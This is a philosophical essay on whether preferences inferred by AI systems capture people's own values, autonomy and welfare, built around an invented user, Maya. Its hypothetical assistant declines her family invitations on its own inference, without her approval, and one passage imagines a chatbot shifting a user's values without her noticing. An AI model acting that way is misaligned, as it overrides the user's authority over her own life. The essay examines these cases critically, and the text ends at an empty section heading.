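# Whether preferences inferred by AI can capture people's own values and self-government

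## What it means for a system to infer preferences

Preference inference means working out what people want from their choices, ratings, conversations or records, without asking them to state it directly. The idea comes from economics, and AI systems now apply it on a very large scale. A video feed infers tastes from clicks. Companies train chatbots partly on judgements about which of two answers is better. In autumn 2026, several companies released personal assistants that, if given access, learn what users want from their mail, calendars and chats, and act on it.

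Personal autonomy means governing one's own life by one's own motives. Collective self-government means that a people makes the decisions that bind it, through procedures its members can regard as theirs. A system that infers what people want might serve both of these old ideals by sparing people the work of spelling everything out. But it might also bypass these ideals, even when it guesses correctly, if they require people to endorse or decide things themselves.

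Maya, an invented user, has such an assistant, which infers from her calendar, purchases and chats that she ranks work above family. It predicts her choices well, including that she will choose a meeting when it conflicts with a family dinner, so it starts declining family invitations for her. But Maya says she wants to become someone who chooses differently.

Most of the case resembles products that already exist. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that learns from conversations and makes unprompted suggestions, drawing on details a person mentioned only once. People downloaded its app more than 10 million times in little over a month, according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy*. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026), OpenAI promises assistants that learn what matters to a user and help before the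 user asks. Both companies limit what their assistants can do on their own. Muse checks with its user before it sends an email or buys anything, and a dot with no assigned task can read messages but not send them, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. Maya's assistant is roughly one of these products without the approval step.

### Preferences, the evidence for them, and values

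A preference is a ranking of one option above another. People can show it in a choice, put it into words, or keep it in mind. Economists call preferences read from choices *revealed* and those put into words *stated*. An *inferred* preference is a ranking that a system attributes to someone based on such evidence. The assistant inferred from Maya's skipped dinners that she ranks work above family, and that conclusion could be wrong.

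A person's instructions can leave out preferences that their choices reveal. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a terrible layover because they hadn't thought to rule one out. In their experiment, 267 American adults each chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent to choose for them, and then made 13 new choices themselves. An AI model predicted 74% of the new choices when it saw only a person's earlier choices, and 71% when it saw only their written instructions. As few as two past choices did as well as the instructions. The gap almost disappeared when an AI wrote the instructions, so the information could be put into words, but people had trouble doing it.

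Three points is not a large difference, and how it was measured matters more than its size. Ellis and Huang scored people's words by how well they predicted people's choices. That is sensible for lotteries, but Maya's words would score very poorly, because her point is that she does not want her future choices to resemble her past ones.

Her actions may also be a poor guide to what she cares about for more ordinary reasons. Li (2026) points out in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that people act under constraint or trade one value against another, and so behave in ways that don't match their values. One old response is to replace actual preferences with *idealised* ones, meaning what a person would want if better informed, more rational or more reflective. Nobody can observe those directly, so a system that relies on them has to infer them too.

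Values differ from preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preference a "thin" concept because it encodes that one option is better than another but not why. Even that ranking can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a considered judgement in its favour, and in Maya's case these may well differ. Values such as honesty, health or beauty are "thick" concepts, which describe as well as evaluate, and they provide the reasons from which people construct their preferences.

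Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system ignorant of people's reasons is unlikely to extend their preferences to new options in ways they would endorse. Two Mayas, for example, could have identical calendars. One skips dinners because she loves her work, the other because she is paying off her brother's debts and regards the overtime as something she does for her family. The ranking "work above family" predicts both equally well until the debt is paid or an employer offers a month's paid leave. It then fails for one of them, and nothing in the ranking shows which one.

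They also name the opposing view preferentism. It holds that preferences can represent values and that AI should be aligned, or made to act as people would want, by satisfying those preferences. This view seems to be common. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and judged that 79% never define or describe values and that 82% use preferences as a substitute for them. These figures should be discounted somewhat. The sample started from four well-known papers, mostly about training on human feedback, and added work from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, so it leans towards researchers who already use preference data. The annotators also agreed only about three quarters of the time on whether a paper defined values. But much of today's training practice is based on the literature surveyed.

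### How the inference works

A recommendation feed uses clicks, viewing time and similar traces to estimate how likely a user is to engage with each available item, then puts the most likely items at the top. Treating these estimates as evidence of preference requires a further assumption, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find in many papers on recommendation, that people engage most with whatever they find most rewarding. The traces alone don't show whether someone wanted to watch a video or failed to resist it.

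Inverse reinforcement learning works on longer stretches of behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that gives points to outcomes, and the system searches for behaviour that earns many points. The inverse method starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Maya's evenings look like a competent pursuit of her goals if finished work earns many points and family dinners earn few, but a very incompetent one if the points are reversed, so the system selects the rule that favours work. This inference depends on an assumption about how competently people pursue what they want. The usual assumption, which has limits, is that people choose better options more often, but not always.

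Chatbot developers mostly infer preferences from comparisons. A rater reads a request and two candidate answers and picks the better one. The developer uses many such picks to train a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts how much people will prefer an answer and scores it accordingly. Training adjusts the function until the answers that raters picked tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. The reward model is useful because it can score millions of answers that no rater saw. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A more recent variant, direct preference optimisation, also learns from preference data but has no separate reward model.

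A reward model of this kind predicts what its raters like in answers, and it may not reflect Maya's preferences at all. Among the papers Smart and colleagues reviewed, those that gave the number of raters generally had fewer than 100, with one exception that had 13,000. The review also quotes the developers of an early instruction-following model, who said they had aligned it to the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers".

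Digital twins, at the other extreme, are AI models built to answer or choose as one particular person would. A twin can be made simply by giving a general-purpose language model material about the person, such as an interview, a questionnaire or a message history, and telling it to respond as that person. The instruction printed in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) tells the model to treat someone's past answers "as behavioral evidence, not as a script to copy". *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) looks for this material in records that firms already hold, such as those from loyalty programmes and repeated customer surveys, and concedes that every twin loses something of the person it models.

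In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2026) built AI twins of 1,052 American adults using survey answers and a two-hour spoken interview with each person, conducted by an AI interviewer. Twins built from both sources matched people's answers to held-out questions from a standard social survey 72.8% of the time. The people themselves, asked again two weeks later, matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Giving the most common answer for everyone scores 59.3%, so the twins closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. The interviews and surveys did not improve predictions in economic games with real money at stake. Other twins have done much worse. *Who are you?* (2026) cites a test in which twins built from more than 500 answers per person correlated with that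 person's own responses at only 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match.

### Ratings and written rules

Companies in 2026 infer preferences from human ratings to train assistants, but they also write down how they want a model to behave and train it towards that document. In 2023 Anthropic described a training phase in which feedback from an AI, guided by a list of principles called a constitution, replaced human feedback. The company's current constitution is a long explanatory text with a larger role. Anthropic explained in January 2026 that its model Claude uses the constitution to generate training conversations and to rank possible responses. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude also critiques and revises its own answers in light of the principles, so that training does not rely solely on human feedback. OpenAI trains its models towards a comparable document, the Model Spec, and tests them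 against it. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), no single method teaches everything in the document.

A "preference" in the training data means something different when a model ranks the answers by consulting a document. A human rater's choice is evidence, however slight, of what somebody likes. The model's ranking applies what the people who wrote the document decided, so it isn't evidence of what the public likes. Whether a company should make those decisions is a fair question, but better measurement won't answer it.

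Assistants also infer preferences while in use. In OpenAI's document, many defaults are the model's best guess at what to do when the user has expressed no preference. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* tells Claude to look for a user's immediate desires, the final goals behind them, and the unspoken standards a good answer should meet, such as staying in the programming language the user is already working in. It also tells Claude to respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives, to avoid assuming too much about what someone "really" wants, and to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. One passage accepts a user's reliance on Claude if the user would endorse it on reflection, which is an idealised preference and much harder to check than a prediction of what they will choose tomorrow. These are statements of intent, and Anthropic says that Claude's behaviour may fall short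 of them.

### Accuracy, ownership and authority

Maya's complaint about her assistant could be about **accuracy**, meaning whether it has got her preferences right. It could be about **ownership** (sometimes called "authenticity"), the relation that makes a value or purpose a person's own rather than merely a force acting in them. Or it could be about **authority**, the standing to have one's decision count because one made it, whether or not others could have predicted it.

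The assistant's predictions match Maya's calendar well, but she may be taking those meetings because her manager punishes absence, and the forecast would be the same whether she loved her job or dreaded it. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) observes that standard evaluations assess preferred outputs or performance against set criteria, and do not directly measure whether a particular user sees her own values in what an agent does. Maya's remark that she wants to choose differently is evidence that the ranking isn't her own, but it isn't proof, since people also announce resolutions they hold lightly. Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give such endorsement, meaning a person's approval or disapproval of her own motives.

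Suppose Maya now thinks it over and concludes that work does come first for her. The ranking is then accurate and her own. Even so, a friend who knew her mind perfectly would overstep if he declined her invitation to her mother's seventieth birthday without being asked. Whether better guessing weakens Maya's claim to decide depends on why she has it. It does if we protect such decisions only because other people usually guess badly, but not if her claim rests on its being her life.

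Permission also does not guarantee accuracy or ownership. If Maya tells the assistant to handle every invitation as it sees fit, it acts with her authority but can still turn down the one cousin she would have crossed the country to see. She might also have handed over the job out of exhaustion, a motive she would disown once rested. Ownership does not guarantee accuracy either, since Maya could sincerely endorse a profile that reads "family first" even though it predicts almost nothing she does.

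Acting on an inference also makes it harder to test. When the assistant only made forecasts, Maya's choice between a meeting and a dinner showed whether its forecast was right. Once it declines the dinners for her, she no longer faces that choice, and her calendar shows working evenings that the assistant arranged. If it counts those evenings as new evidence of her preferences, it will become more confident in its inference without having learned anything more about her.

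These questions are also distinct when a system infers the preferences of a whole people. A model might forecast a referendum to within a percentage point, but the majority it forecasts might rest on a false rumour, and voters might be angry to discover they had believed it. Even if their opinions are settled and well informed, the forecast isn't a vote, and no citizen has yet had the chance to persuade the others to change their minds.

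## Philosophical theories of what makes a purpose one's own

When people act out of a craving, a phobia or a guilty reflex, they sometimes say they acted in spite of themselves. They mean that the motive wasn't really theirs, except in the plain sense that nobody else had it. Philosophers widely agree that brainwashing and addiction can take away people's self-government, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), but they disagree about how. The disagreement matters for Maya's assistant because each theory makes self-government depend on different facts. Some theories look to her psychology today, which a system with enough data might infer. Others look to how she came to want what she wants, or how she reasons about it, and her recent choices contain little evidence of either.

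### Wanting a desire to win

Much of the modern discussion goes back to Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, reprinted in *Free Will* (Watson 1982), which describes three drug addicts. All three have the same physiological addiction and take the drug. The first hates his craving and always fights it, without success. The second may scheme cleverly to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants this desire to move him. The third is delighted to be an addict and would try to bring the craving back if it faded.

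Frankfurt distinguishes three drug addicts by their desires about their desires. Wanting the drug is a first-order desire, and wanting to have or lack that desire is a second-order one. He thinks the essential kind of second-order desire is a *second-order volition*, which means wanting a particular desire to be the one that leads to action. The unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain to determine what he does, so he can truthfully say that the force driving him to the drug is not his own. The willing addict wants his craving to determine what he does, and therefore takes the drug of his own free will even though he couldn't stop. The third addict has no view about which desire he acts on, so he has no second-order volitions. Frankfurt calls him a wanton and puts animals and very young children in the same class.

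On Frankfurt's 1971 account, whether a purpose is one's own depends on which desires one wants to act on, not just which desires one wants to have. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to feel a craving for a drug so that he can understand his patients, but has no wish to take it. When Maya says in a chat window that she wants to become someone who chooses differently, she could mean either of two things. Like the doctor, she may want to feel a stronger pull towards her family, perhaps because she would think better of herself, without wanting it to change what she does. Or she may want that pull to determine what she does, in which case the ranking "work above family" isn't her own on Frankfurt's account, however well it predicts her choices.

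The three addicts could have identical drug purchase records but differ in what they say, how they struggle, and what they would do if the craving weakened. A system with only these records would miss those differences, but one with more data could in principle infer them. A second-order volition is a present state of mind, and people often have one without deliberating about it. A digital twin might predict Maya's answer to "do you want this desire to win?" about as well as it predicts her other answers.

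Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that a second-order volition is only another desire, so it's unclear why it should represent what the person really wants. Adding it to a conflict merely increases "the number of contenders". Someone might not care which of his second-order desires wins, just as the wanton doesn't care which first-order desire does. A third-order desire would raise the same question, and so on without end. Frankfurt had foreseen this regress and argued that a *decisive* commitment ends it, because the person has decided that no further question remains. Watson thought this arbitrary. If the commitment is what makes a desire the person's own, the hierarchy of desires doesn't help explain why it is.

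Frankfurt revised his answer several times. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, he argued in a later essay that it is not arbitrary for a person to stop deliberating when she has no reservations and sees no reason to continue. She might be mistaken, but that is true of anyone who makes a decision. He then turned to "satisfaction" with one's motives, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* explains as an absence of "restlessness or resistance". By his 2004 lectures, published as Frankfurt (2005), *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, he regarded identification with one's own motives as normal. He held that people accept most of what they find in themselves, "with a welcoming approval, or in weary resignation", and that they make it their own by accepting it.

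This stops the regress, but resignation seems a weak form of ownership. If Maya argued with herself for years and then gave up, her overwork would count as her own from about the time she stopped minding it. Killmister reports in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that the philosophers Michael Bratman and David Velleman raised a similar worry about approval that comes from depression or ennui. The later account would also let an assistant presume that any habit is a person's own unless it found signs of struggle.

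The lectures also describe caring, which requires more than being willing to act on a desire. Someone can want to flick away a crumb, be willing to act on that desire, and not care about it at all. Frankfurt says that to *care* about something is to want to keep wanting it, to feel it as a lapse if the desire is neglected, and to be disposed to revive it. A slack month at the office would then help show what Maya cares about. She might look for more work, or she might notice that she has stopped missing her family and be alarmed enough to book a train home. Much of that would show up in her messages and calendar.

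Frankfurt also thinks that what a person cares about is a "straightforwardly factual" question and that people can't change the answer at will. Maya could therefore be wrong about what she cares about, and her assistant could be right. But he thinks ownership is also partly something people do. They become responsible for their characters by *taking* responsibility, identifying with some of their dispositions and struggling against others. A system might infer that Maya has done this, but the inference would not replace her doing it.

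### Valuing something and merely wanting it

Watson's own theory replaces the hierarchy of desires with separate sources of motivation that can conflict. A person's *valuational system* is the set of considerations that, combined with her factual beliefs, produces her judgements about what to do all things considered. Her *motivational system* is whatever actually moves her to act. The two must largely overlap, since valuing something involves wanting it, but they can diverge. Watson describes a squash player who is losing humiliatingly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. The player places no value on this outcome, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

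That raises a difficulty for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. If the player swings, the method will tend to assign some reward to the swing, unless it treats the swing as a mistake. Watson would say that this reward measures the strength of an urge and has nothing to do with the player's values.

He also has a better answer to the regress than Frankfurt's, I think it is fair to say, because he changes where deliberation starts.

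People usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, rather than which of their desires they should act on. Their answer then gives them a reason to want to act on the matching desire. No one can step back from all her values at once, because she needs some of them to criticise the rest.

The theory allows a less flattering reading of Maya's remark. Watson warns that upbringing can leave people with attitudes that feel like values but are not. In an example close to her case, someone is reluctant to move away from his family and feels a pang at the thought, but only because of acculturation, not because of any current judgement. Maya's wish to be at the dinner table might be guilt of this kind. Then "work above family" could express her values, and her resolution to change could be the attitude that is not her own. Settling the matter would require knowing what kind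 of life she would describe as good and defensible "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment".

An assistant would have trouble recognising such a moment. Desires can colour people's evaluations while they last, so what Maya types at eleven at night after closing a deal may not match what she thinks before or afterwards. Watson also concedes that it is hard to separate valuing from desiring "in behavioral terms", since both dispose people to pursue things, and two desires for the same thing may differ only in their source. Behaviour still provides a weak check, because if Maya never felt even slightly inclined to attend family dinners, that would count against her claim to value them. To judge more than that, a system would need to know her reasons.

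Frankfurt doubts that a person's considered judgement always shows where she stands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his case of a mother who concludes that she has overriding reason to give up her child for adoption, but cannot recognise herself in doing so. She may be glad to put her need for the relationship above what she judges best. Maya, too, might conclude after careful thought that two more years of late evenings would be best for everyone, and then find that she can't go through with it. Watson's theory implies that the judgement shows where a person stands in such cases, while Frankfurt's later work implies that the refusal does.

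### Plans and policies

*A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman 2017) starts from the fact that people make plans. A plan settles what to do, raises questions about how to do it, and rules out options that don't fit. Bratman also counts policies about how much weight to give something when deliberating as plans. A person's plans and values together make up her practical standpoint. She governs herself at a given moment when a reasonably coherent standpoint guides her choice. To govern herself over time, she must also make choices that connect with one another as the parts of a plan do.

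Bratman borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and fighting with the Free French. The young man thinks the two options can't be weighed on a common scale. If he decides to stay and later changes his mind, he acts on a value of his own each time, yet he governs himself less over time than he would have by sticking to his decision. But Bratman considers it mere stubbornness to stick to a plan when there is conclusive reason to drop it.

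So it matters whether Maya has only expressed a wish or has adopted a policy, such as giving family dinners more weight than routine meetings. If she has adopted one, the assistant's inference describes a standpoint she no longer holds. If she hasn't, her working habits may still express plans she made years ago and never revoked, and these are more her own than a passing regret. Plans are probably easier to detect than most of what the other theories require, because people announce them and write them down. But a policy Maya has just adopted has no track record, so a system that weighs evidence by volume will give more weight to five years of meetings.

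Bratman also argues that a person can successfully control her future behaviour without governing herself. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast and gets past the sirens, but he isn't governing himself while they sing. Maya would do much the same if she told her assistant to refuse all evening meetings and ignore her protests. In ordinary planning, a person expects to act on the intention she has when the time comes, which she will have updated by then. An assistant that still enforces Maya's January resolution in June without checking with her doesn't take that updated intention into account.

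Critics reply that people can govern themselves while defying their plans. Acting out of character is not a failure of self-government, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the objection, and a person may reject even the long-term values behind her plans. Bratman can accept some of this because he separates self-government at a moment from self-government over time. If Maya walks out of a meeting on impulse and drives to her mother's house, he can say that she governs herself that evening, if the choice fits one of her values, but governs herself a little less over the year as a whole.

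### Standing by a motive one thinks silly

Some people seem both to stand behind a motive and to reject it. Killmister calls these conflicts Woody Allen cases, after the film characters who know that their neuroses are unjustified but live by them anyway. In one example, Sally is afraid of flying and drives to her holiday, even though she knows that planes are safer than cars. If Sally only wants to avoid panic, Bratman can say that she doesn't treat her fear as a justifying end. But Killmister then changes the case so that Sally sees the fear as an important part of who she is and thinks she would be untrue to herself if she overrode it.

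This Sally wants her fear to move her and takes it as a reason, so she passes both Frankfurt's test and Bratman's. Neither test accounts for her also thinking the fear is unreasonable. Conversely, a theory on which people are autonomous unless they feel alienated from their motives may count her as not autonomous, which leaves out that she is doing what she thinks she has reason to do.

A defender of the older theories could say that Sally partially endorses her fear and is therefore partly autonomous. Killmister answers that Sally is more autonomous in one respect and less in another, which a single scale can't show. Killmister therefore distinguishes between taking an attitude to be reasonable by one's own standards and taking it to give one a reason for acting. Sally endorses her fear only in the second way.

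This makes it hard to check an inferred profile by asking the person to approve it. Maya might laugh at the line "puts work first" because it is absurd, and still click yes because it is exactly who she is. The click would record that the description fits, but not that she thinks the motive absurd. A designer would have to ask at least whether she thinks the motive reasonable and whether she wants the assistant to act on it.

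Frankfurt warns in his 1971 essay that a severe enough conflict among second-order desires destroys someone "as a person". Others think he overrates unity. Feldman and Hazlett, in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, argue that ambivalence can contribute to a person's wellbeing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Edwina Barvosa-Carter's view that much decision-making is inescapably ambivalent, especially for mixed-race people who have inherited conflicting traditions. If Maya is torn between work and family for good reason, a system that must output one ranking will misdescribe her.

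### Purposes that someone else put there

In another version of the case, Maya has been converted and no longer objects. Three years ago she joined a firm whose founder told recruits every week that only people without ambition go home for dinner, and she has come to agree. She wants work to come first, judges it the most worthwhile thing in her life, plans around it, and sees nothing silly in this. Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman would all have to count the ranking as hers, and so would a system that read her present psychology perfectly.

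Many philosophers find that verdict hard to accept, at least when the influence is as strong as hypnosis or brainwashing. An account based only on the present structure of someone's mind can't distinguish a hypnotist's subject from anyone else. In the introduction to his anthology, Watson asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions its members from birth, might have perfectly effective second-order volitions. He admits in a footnote that the problem applies equally to his own theory.

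Frankfurt accepts the uncomfortable conclusion. In a 1971 footnote, he supposes that someone deliberately made the willing addict an addict, and says that both that person and the addict may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. In the lectures, he holds that people's current effort to define and manage themselves is what counts, "not the story of how we came to be" where we are. He has a point, since people don't choose their parents or much else that shapes their values, and if an unchosen origin were enough to disown a value, they would have hardly any left.

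According to John Christman's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, someone acts autonomously on a desire only if she would not reject it after reflecting, in a minimally rational way, on how she acquired it. The converted Maya passes this test if she could reread the founder's speeches and conclude that he was crude but right, but not if they would make her want to be rid of the ambition he gave her. For Alfred Mele, an autonomous person must be able to reflect critically on her desires and change them in light of that reflection. If the firm had destroyed Maya's ability to question its creed, she would fail Mele's condition even if she felt entirely content.

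Both proposals have problems. A violinist may love playing but hate the teacher who beat her into it, and it is unclear whether she rejects the desire when she condemns its origin. It is also very hard to say which influences corrupt reasoning without already relying on an idea of autonomy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects. The founder may have used Maya's fear of ridicule to influence her while also telling her some true things about her talent. If a theory implies that she should discount the ridicule and keep the truths, it has to explain why.

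If Christman is right, an assistant would need to know both the history of Maya's ranking and how she would react to that history. The history is sometimes available. A company whose video feed showed her three years of clips about ambition may have a fuller record of that influence than she does. Her reaction is harder to establish because, like the idealised preferences of a better-informed Maya, it depends on information she hasn't yet considered. The assistant could try to predict her reaction, or it could show her the record and ask.

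Philosophers disagree about whether a person must actually reflect on a purpose for it to be her own, or whether it is enough that she would still hold it after reflecting. If it is enough that she would, a very good model of Maya might show that the ranking is hers before she has thought about it. If she must actually reflect, even a correct prediction cannot show that the ranking is hers, because she has not yet reflected on it.

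### Responsiveness to reasons

Someone can reflect sincerely on her past and still be badly out of touch with the world. Susan Wolf therefore requires that a responsible agent be able to form, assess and revise her values by appreciating "the True and the Good". John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require less. In their view, the reasons a person recognises, in actual and hypothetical situations, must form a pattern that an outside observer could understand and that is at least minimally grounded in reality. She must also take responsibility for the process that produces her actions, which involves seeing herself as an agent and as a fair target for attitudes such as resentment. All three write mainly about moral responsibility, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents their views as suggesting that someone who doesn't respond to reasons isn't governing herself.

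For the converted Maya, the question becomes what could change her mind. Her father might fall seriously ill, or she might learn that nobody reads the reports she stays late to write. If she would still take every meeting and couldn't see why anyone thought these facts relevant, she fails the test. A system could infer little about this from five uneventful years of her calendars, and might infer more from how she responded to one family emergency.

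Wolf's version requires somebody to judge which reasons are good. An assistant that applied it would need a view about how much family dinners matter, and could then classify Maya's disagreement as incompetence. Knutzen (2020), in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, defends a theory of this kind that puts tracking what really matters ahead of authenticity. He argues that such theories need not lead to illiberal politics. Even if he is right, a company that built its own list of good reasons into a personal assistant would have great power over people who disagreed with the list.

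Othello is the standard counterexample to the view that self-government requires responsiveness to reasons. He acts against good reasons when he kills Desdemona, but he is still the author of the killing. Many would say the same even if jealousy had made him incapable of weighing the evidence of her innocence. A defender can reply that Othello wanted to act on good reasons, and so never authorised the murder of a faithful wife. But that reply seems to turn every serious mistake into a loss of self-government, which can't be right. Responsiveness also doesn't rule out manipulation, since someone might tamper with a person's brain in a way that left her endorsements highly responsive to reasons.

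### Self-trust and other people

Relational theorists, such as Paul Benson, Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, look at how other people affect a person's capacity to govern herself, and how they can stop her from developing the self-respect and self-trust she needs to form her own point of view. The usual test case is Thomas Hill's deferential wife, which Knutzen discusses at length. She wears what her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants, forms few interests or ideals of her own, and is proud to serve him. Nobody forces her to defer. On Gerald Dworkin's theory, she is autonomous because she freely chooses to do so, but Benson and Andrea Westlund think her autonomy is defective.

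On Benson's side of this dispute, the converted Maya's autonomy depends both on whether she approves of her late evenings and on whether she thinks her own opinion about them is worth defending against her manager's. Marina Oshana and some others give weight to the social relations themselves, so the manager's power over Maya could count against her autonomy even if she never thinks about it. An assistant with access to her email might see evidence of that power, but her self-trust would be harder to observe because it shows mainly when somebody challenges her. If Maya began asking the assistant every evening what she really wanted to do, her dependence on it would also be a relation to examine.

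This approach risks condescension. We call a decision autonomous partly to protect it from interference for the person's own good, and a theorist who finds the deferential wife's autonomy defective may seem to remove that protection. Relational theorists can reply that a defect in someone's autonomy doesn't entitle anyone else to run her life. That reply is sound, but it means ownership can't be the only reason to leave people's decisions to them.

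### The dispute over inauthentic value shifts

These theories bear directly on a recent argument about chatbots in *Inauthentic Value Shifts* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2026), which defends a concern the three first raised in 2025. Citing emerging evidence that people's values can change through interaction with AI without their noticing, they argue that this can alienate people from their practical identity, roughly the conception of themselves that guides how they live. They want designers to take account of these changes. They see a special danger for cultures that are not "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), because language models tend to align closely with WEIRD values.

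Aboodi (2025) objected that value shifts may be a problem when they result from manipulation, but that inauthenticity is not a separate problem. Aboodi also objected that the concern with authenticity and autonomy is peculiar to WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) cultures.

A case without a manipulator helps with the first objection. Maya spends a year discussing her schedule with a chatbot that, because of patterns in its training data, treats career progress as the natural measure of a good week. Nobody intended this or stood to gain from it. By December she puts work first and hasn't noticed the change. If manipulation is the only possible problem, it is hard to see one here. On Christman's theory there may well be a problem, because Maya might reject her new ranking if she learned where it came from, even though nobody meant to influence her. Frankfurt's theory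 implies a stronger version of Aboodi's view, that even a manipulated value can be a person's own if she now accepts it, though the manipulator may still have wronged her.

Buijsman and colleagues therefore need a selective condition similar to Christman's historical one. A close friend or a new city can also change people's values without their noticing, and few would call all such changes inauthentic. Maya might not mind learning that a friend had influenced her but be upset to learn that a chatbot had. If so, the shift is inauthentic partly because of what she thinks about chatbots, and a user who thought better of them could undergo the same shift and still regard her new values as her own.

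The charge of parochialism has some historical support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the ideal of being one's own person through the Romantics, John Stuart Mill and the existentialists, all of them European. But theories of ownership needn't favour individualists. Frankfurt's places no restriction on where values come from, so a person can identify wholeheartedly with the demands of her family or her faith. People may also object to the same loss in other terms. A man who grew up believing that sons should defer to their fathers might stop believing it after a year with a chatbot. If he came to regret the change, he might speak of duty or respect rather than being true to himself. Buijsman and colleagues could therefore be right that he had lost something he valued, even if Aboodi is right that the vocabulary of being true to oneself is local.

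However the shift is described, detecting it requires some record of what the person valued before it began. If Maya installs her assistant in December, after the year with the chatbot, it can learn only from her later ranking. Its predictions may be excellent even though it cannot detect that her ranking changed.

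## Philosophical theories of welfare as the satisfaction of preferences

Even if Maya would reject the way she came to put work first, acting on that ranking might still be good for her. *Welfare*, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for her, as distinct from how moral it is or how much she governs it herself. According to one leading theory, her life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. If that theory is right, a system that correctly infers what people want for themselves and provides it makes their lives better.

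Hedonism, the older rival to preference theories, measures a life by its balance of pleasure over pain. The best-known objection to it is Robert Nozick's experience machine. The machine would give Maya any experience she liked, such as writing a great novel, and she would believe it was real. Many people think she would be missing something, and a preference theory explains this by the fact that she wanted to write a novel and hasn't written one.

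Economists had a more practical reason to adopt the theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. Pleasures are in people's heads and hard to compare from one person to another, whereas choices reveal preferences and money gives a scale for them. The theory also seems respectful, since it doesn't impose someone else's list of what is good for people. Companies that run recommendation feeds have similar reasons to like it, because clicks are much easier to record than happiness.

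### Which preferences count

In the simplest version of the theory, a person is better off when they get whatever they want now. But a boy furious with his mother may briefly want to do himself serious harm, and he is better off if he doesn't do it.

Derek Parfit's drug example is an objection to theories that measure welfare by adding up satisfied desires over a whole life. The drug is free, never runs out and gives no pleasure, but anyone who starts taking it wakes each morning with a strong desire for it and suffers if they go without. Taking it satisfies one more strong desire every day, so these theories imply that people would be better off starting, which hardly anyone would accept. The same theories would count an app as good for people if it trained them to want to check it each morning and then let them.

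One revision of the theory gives priority to preferences about the shape of one's whole life, such as not wanting to be an addict. But people can have such preferences without knowing the alternatives. The encyclopedia gives the example of an orphan, raised to be a monk, who chooses to stay in the monastery because he has no idea what life as a cook or a gardener would be like. He might be better off outside the monastery.

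Better information might resolve the monk's case, but it doesn't resolve another of Parfit's. You meet a stranger on a train who has an illness that may kill her, and you want very much for her to recover. You never meet again, and years later, when you have forgotten her, she recovers. Your desire is satisfied, but it is hard to believe that your own life has improved. A theorist can reply that only preferences about one's own life count, but must then say which preferences those are. Maya's preference that her brother get out of debt may well be about her own life, while her preference that the snow leopard survive probably isn't, even if she gives money to help with both.

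People also knowingly choose against their own interests. If Maya drives a neighbour to hospital every Thursday, she prefers to do it, but she may be giving something up for his sake. An assistant that served all her preferences would serve her causes and duties as well as her welfare. That might well be better than serving her welfare alone, but much of it wouldn't benefit her.

### Informed preferences

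John Harsanyi, an economist and utilitarian, distinguished *manifest* preferences, which show in behaviour, from *true* preferences, which a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care, and was in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He wanted social policy to satisfy true preferences but exclude hostile ones, such as those arising from envy or malice. This exception is a moral one, since satisfying a malicious preference might still benefit the person who has it.

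Richard Brandt proposed testing desires through a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, which a person could in principle undergo. The person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, vividly and at the right moments, and a desire is rational if it survives. James Griffin tied desire more closely to understanding, counting only desires that a person forms by appreciating what the things desired are like.

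The difference matters because accurate information can change desires without improving them. If someone showed Maya vivid photographs every evening of the microbes on a shared serving spoon, she might lose her wish to eat with her family without discovering that family dinners are bad for her. Griffin can say that she understands the dinners no better than before, but the photographs are harder to exclude under Brandt's procedure. Loeb (1995) argues for abandoning full-information theories because their causal approach cannot answer the questions they apply it to.

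David Velleman raised a related difficulty for Brandt. The same facts can be presented in a table, a story or a film, and each may produce different desires. A system that predicts what Maya would want if she were fully informed has to assume some way of presenting the facts to her, and that assumption could determine its prediction.

### Advice from an improved self

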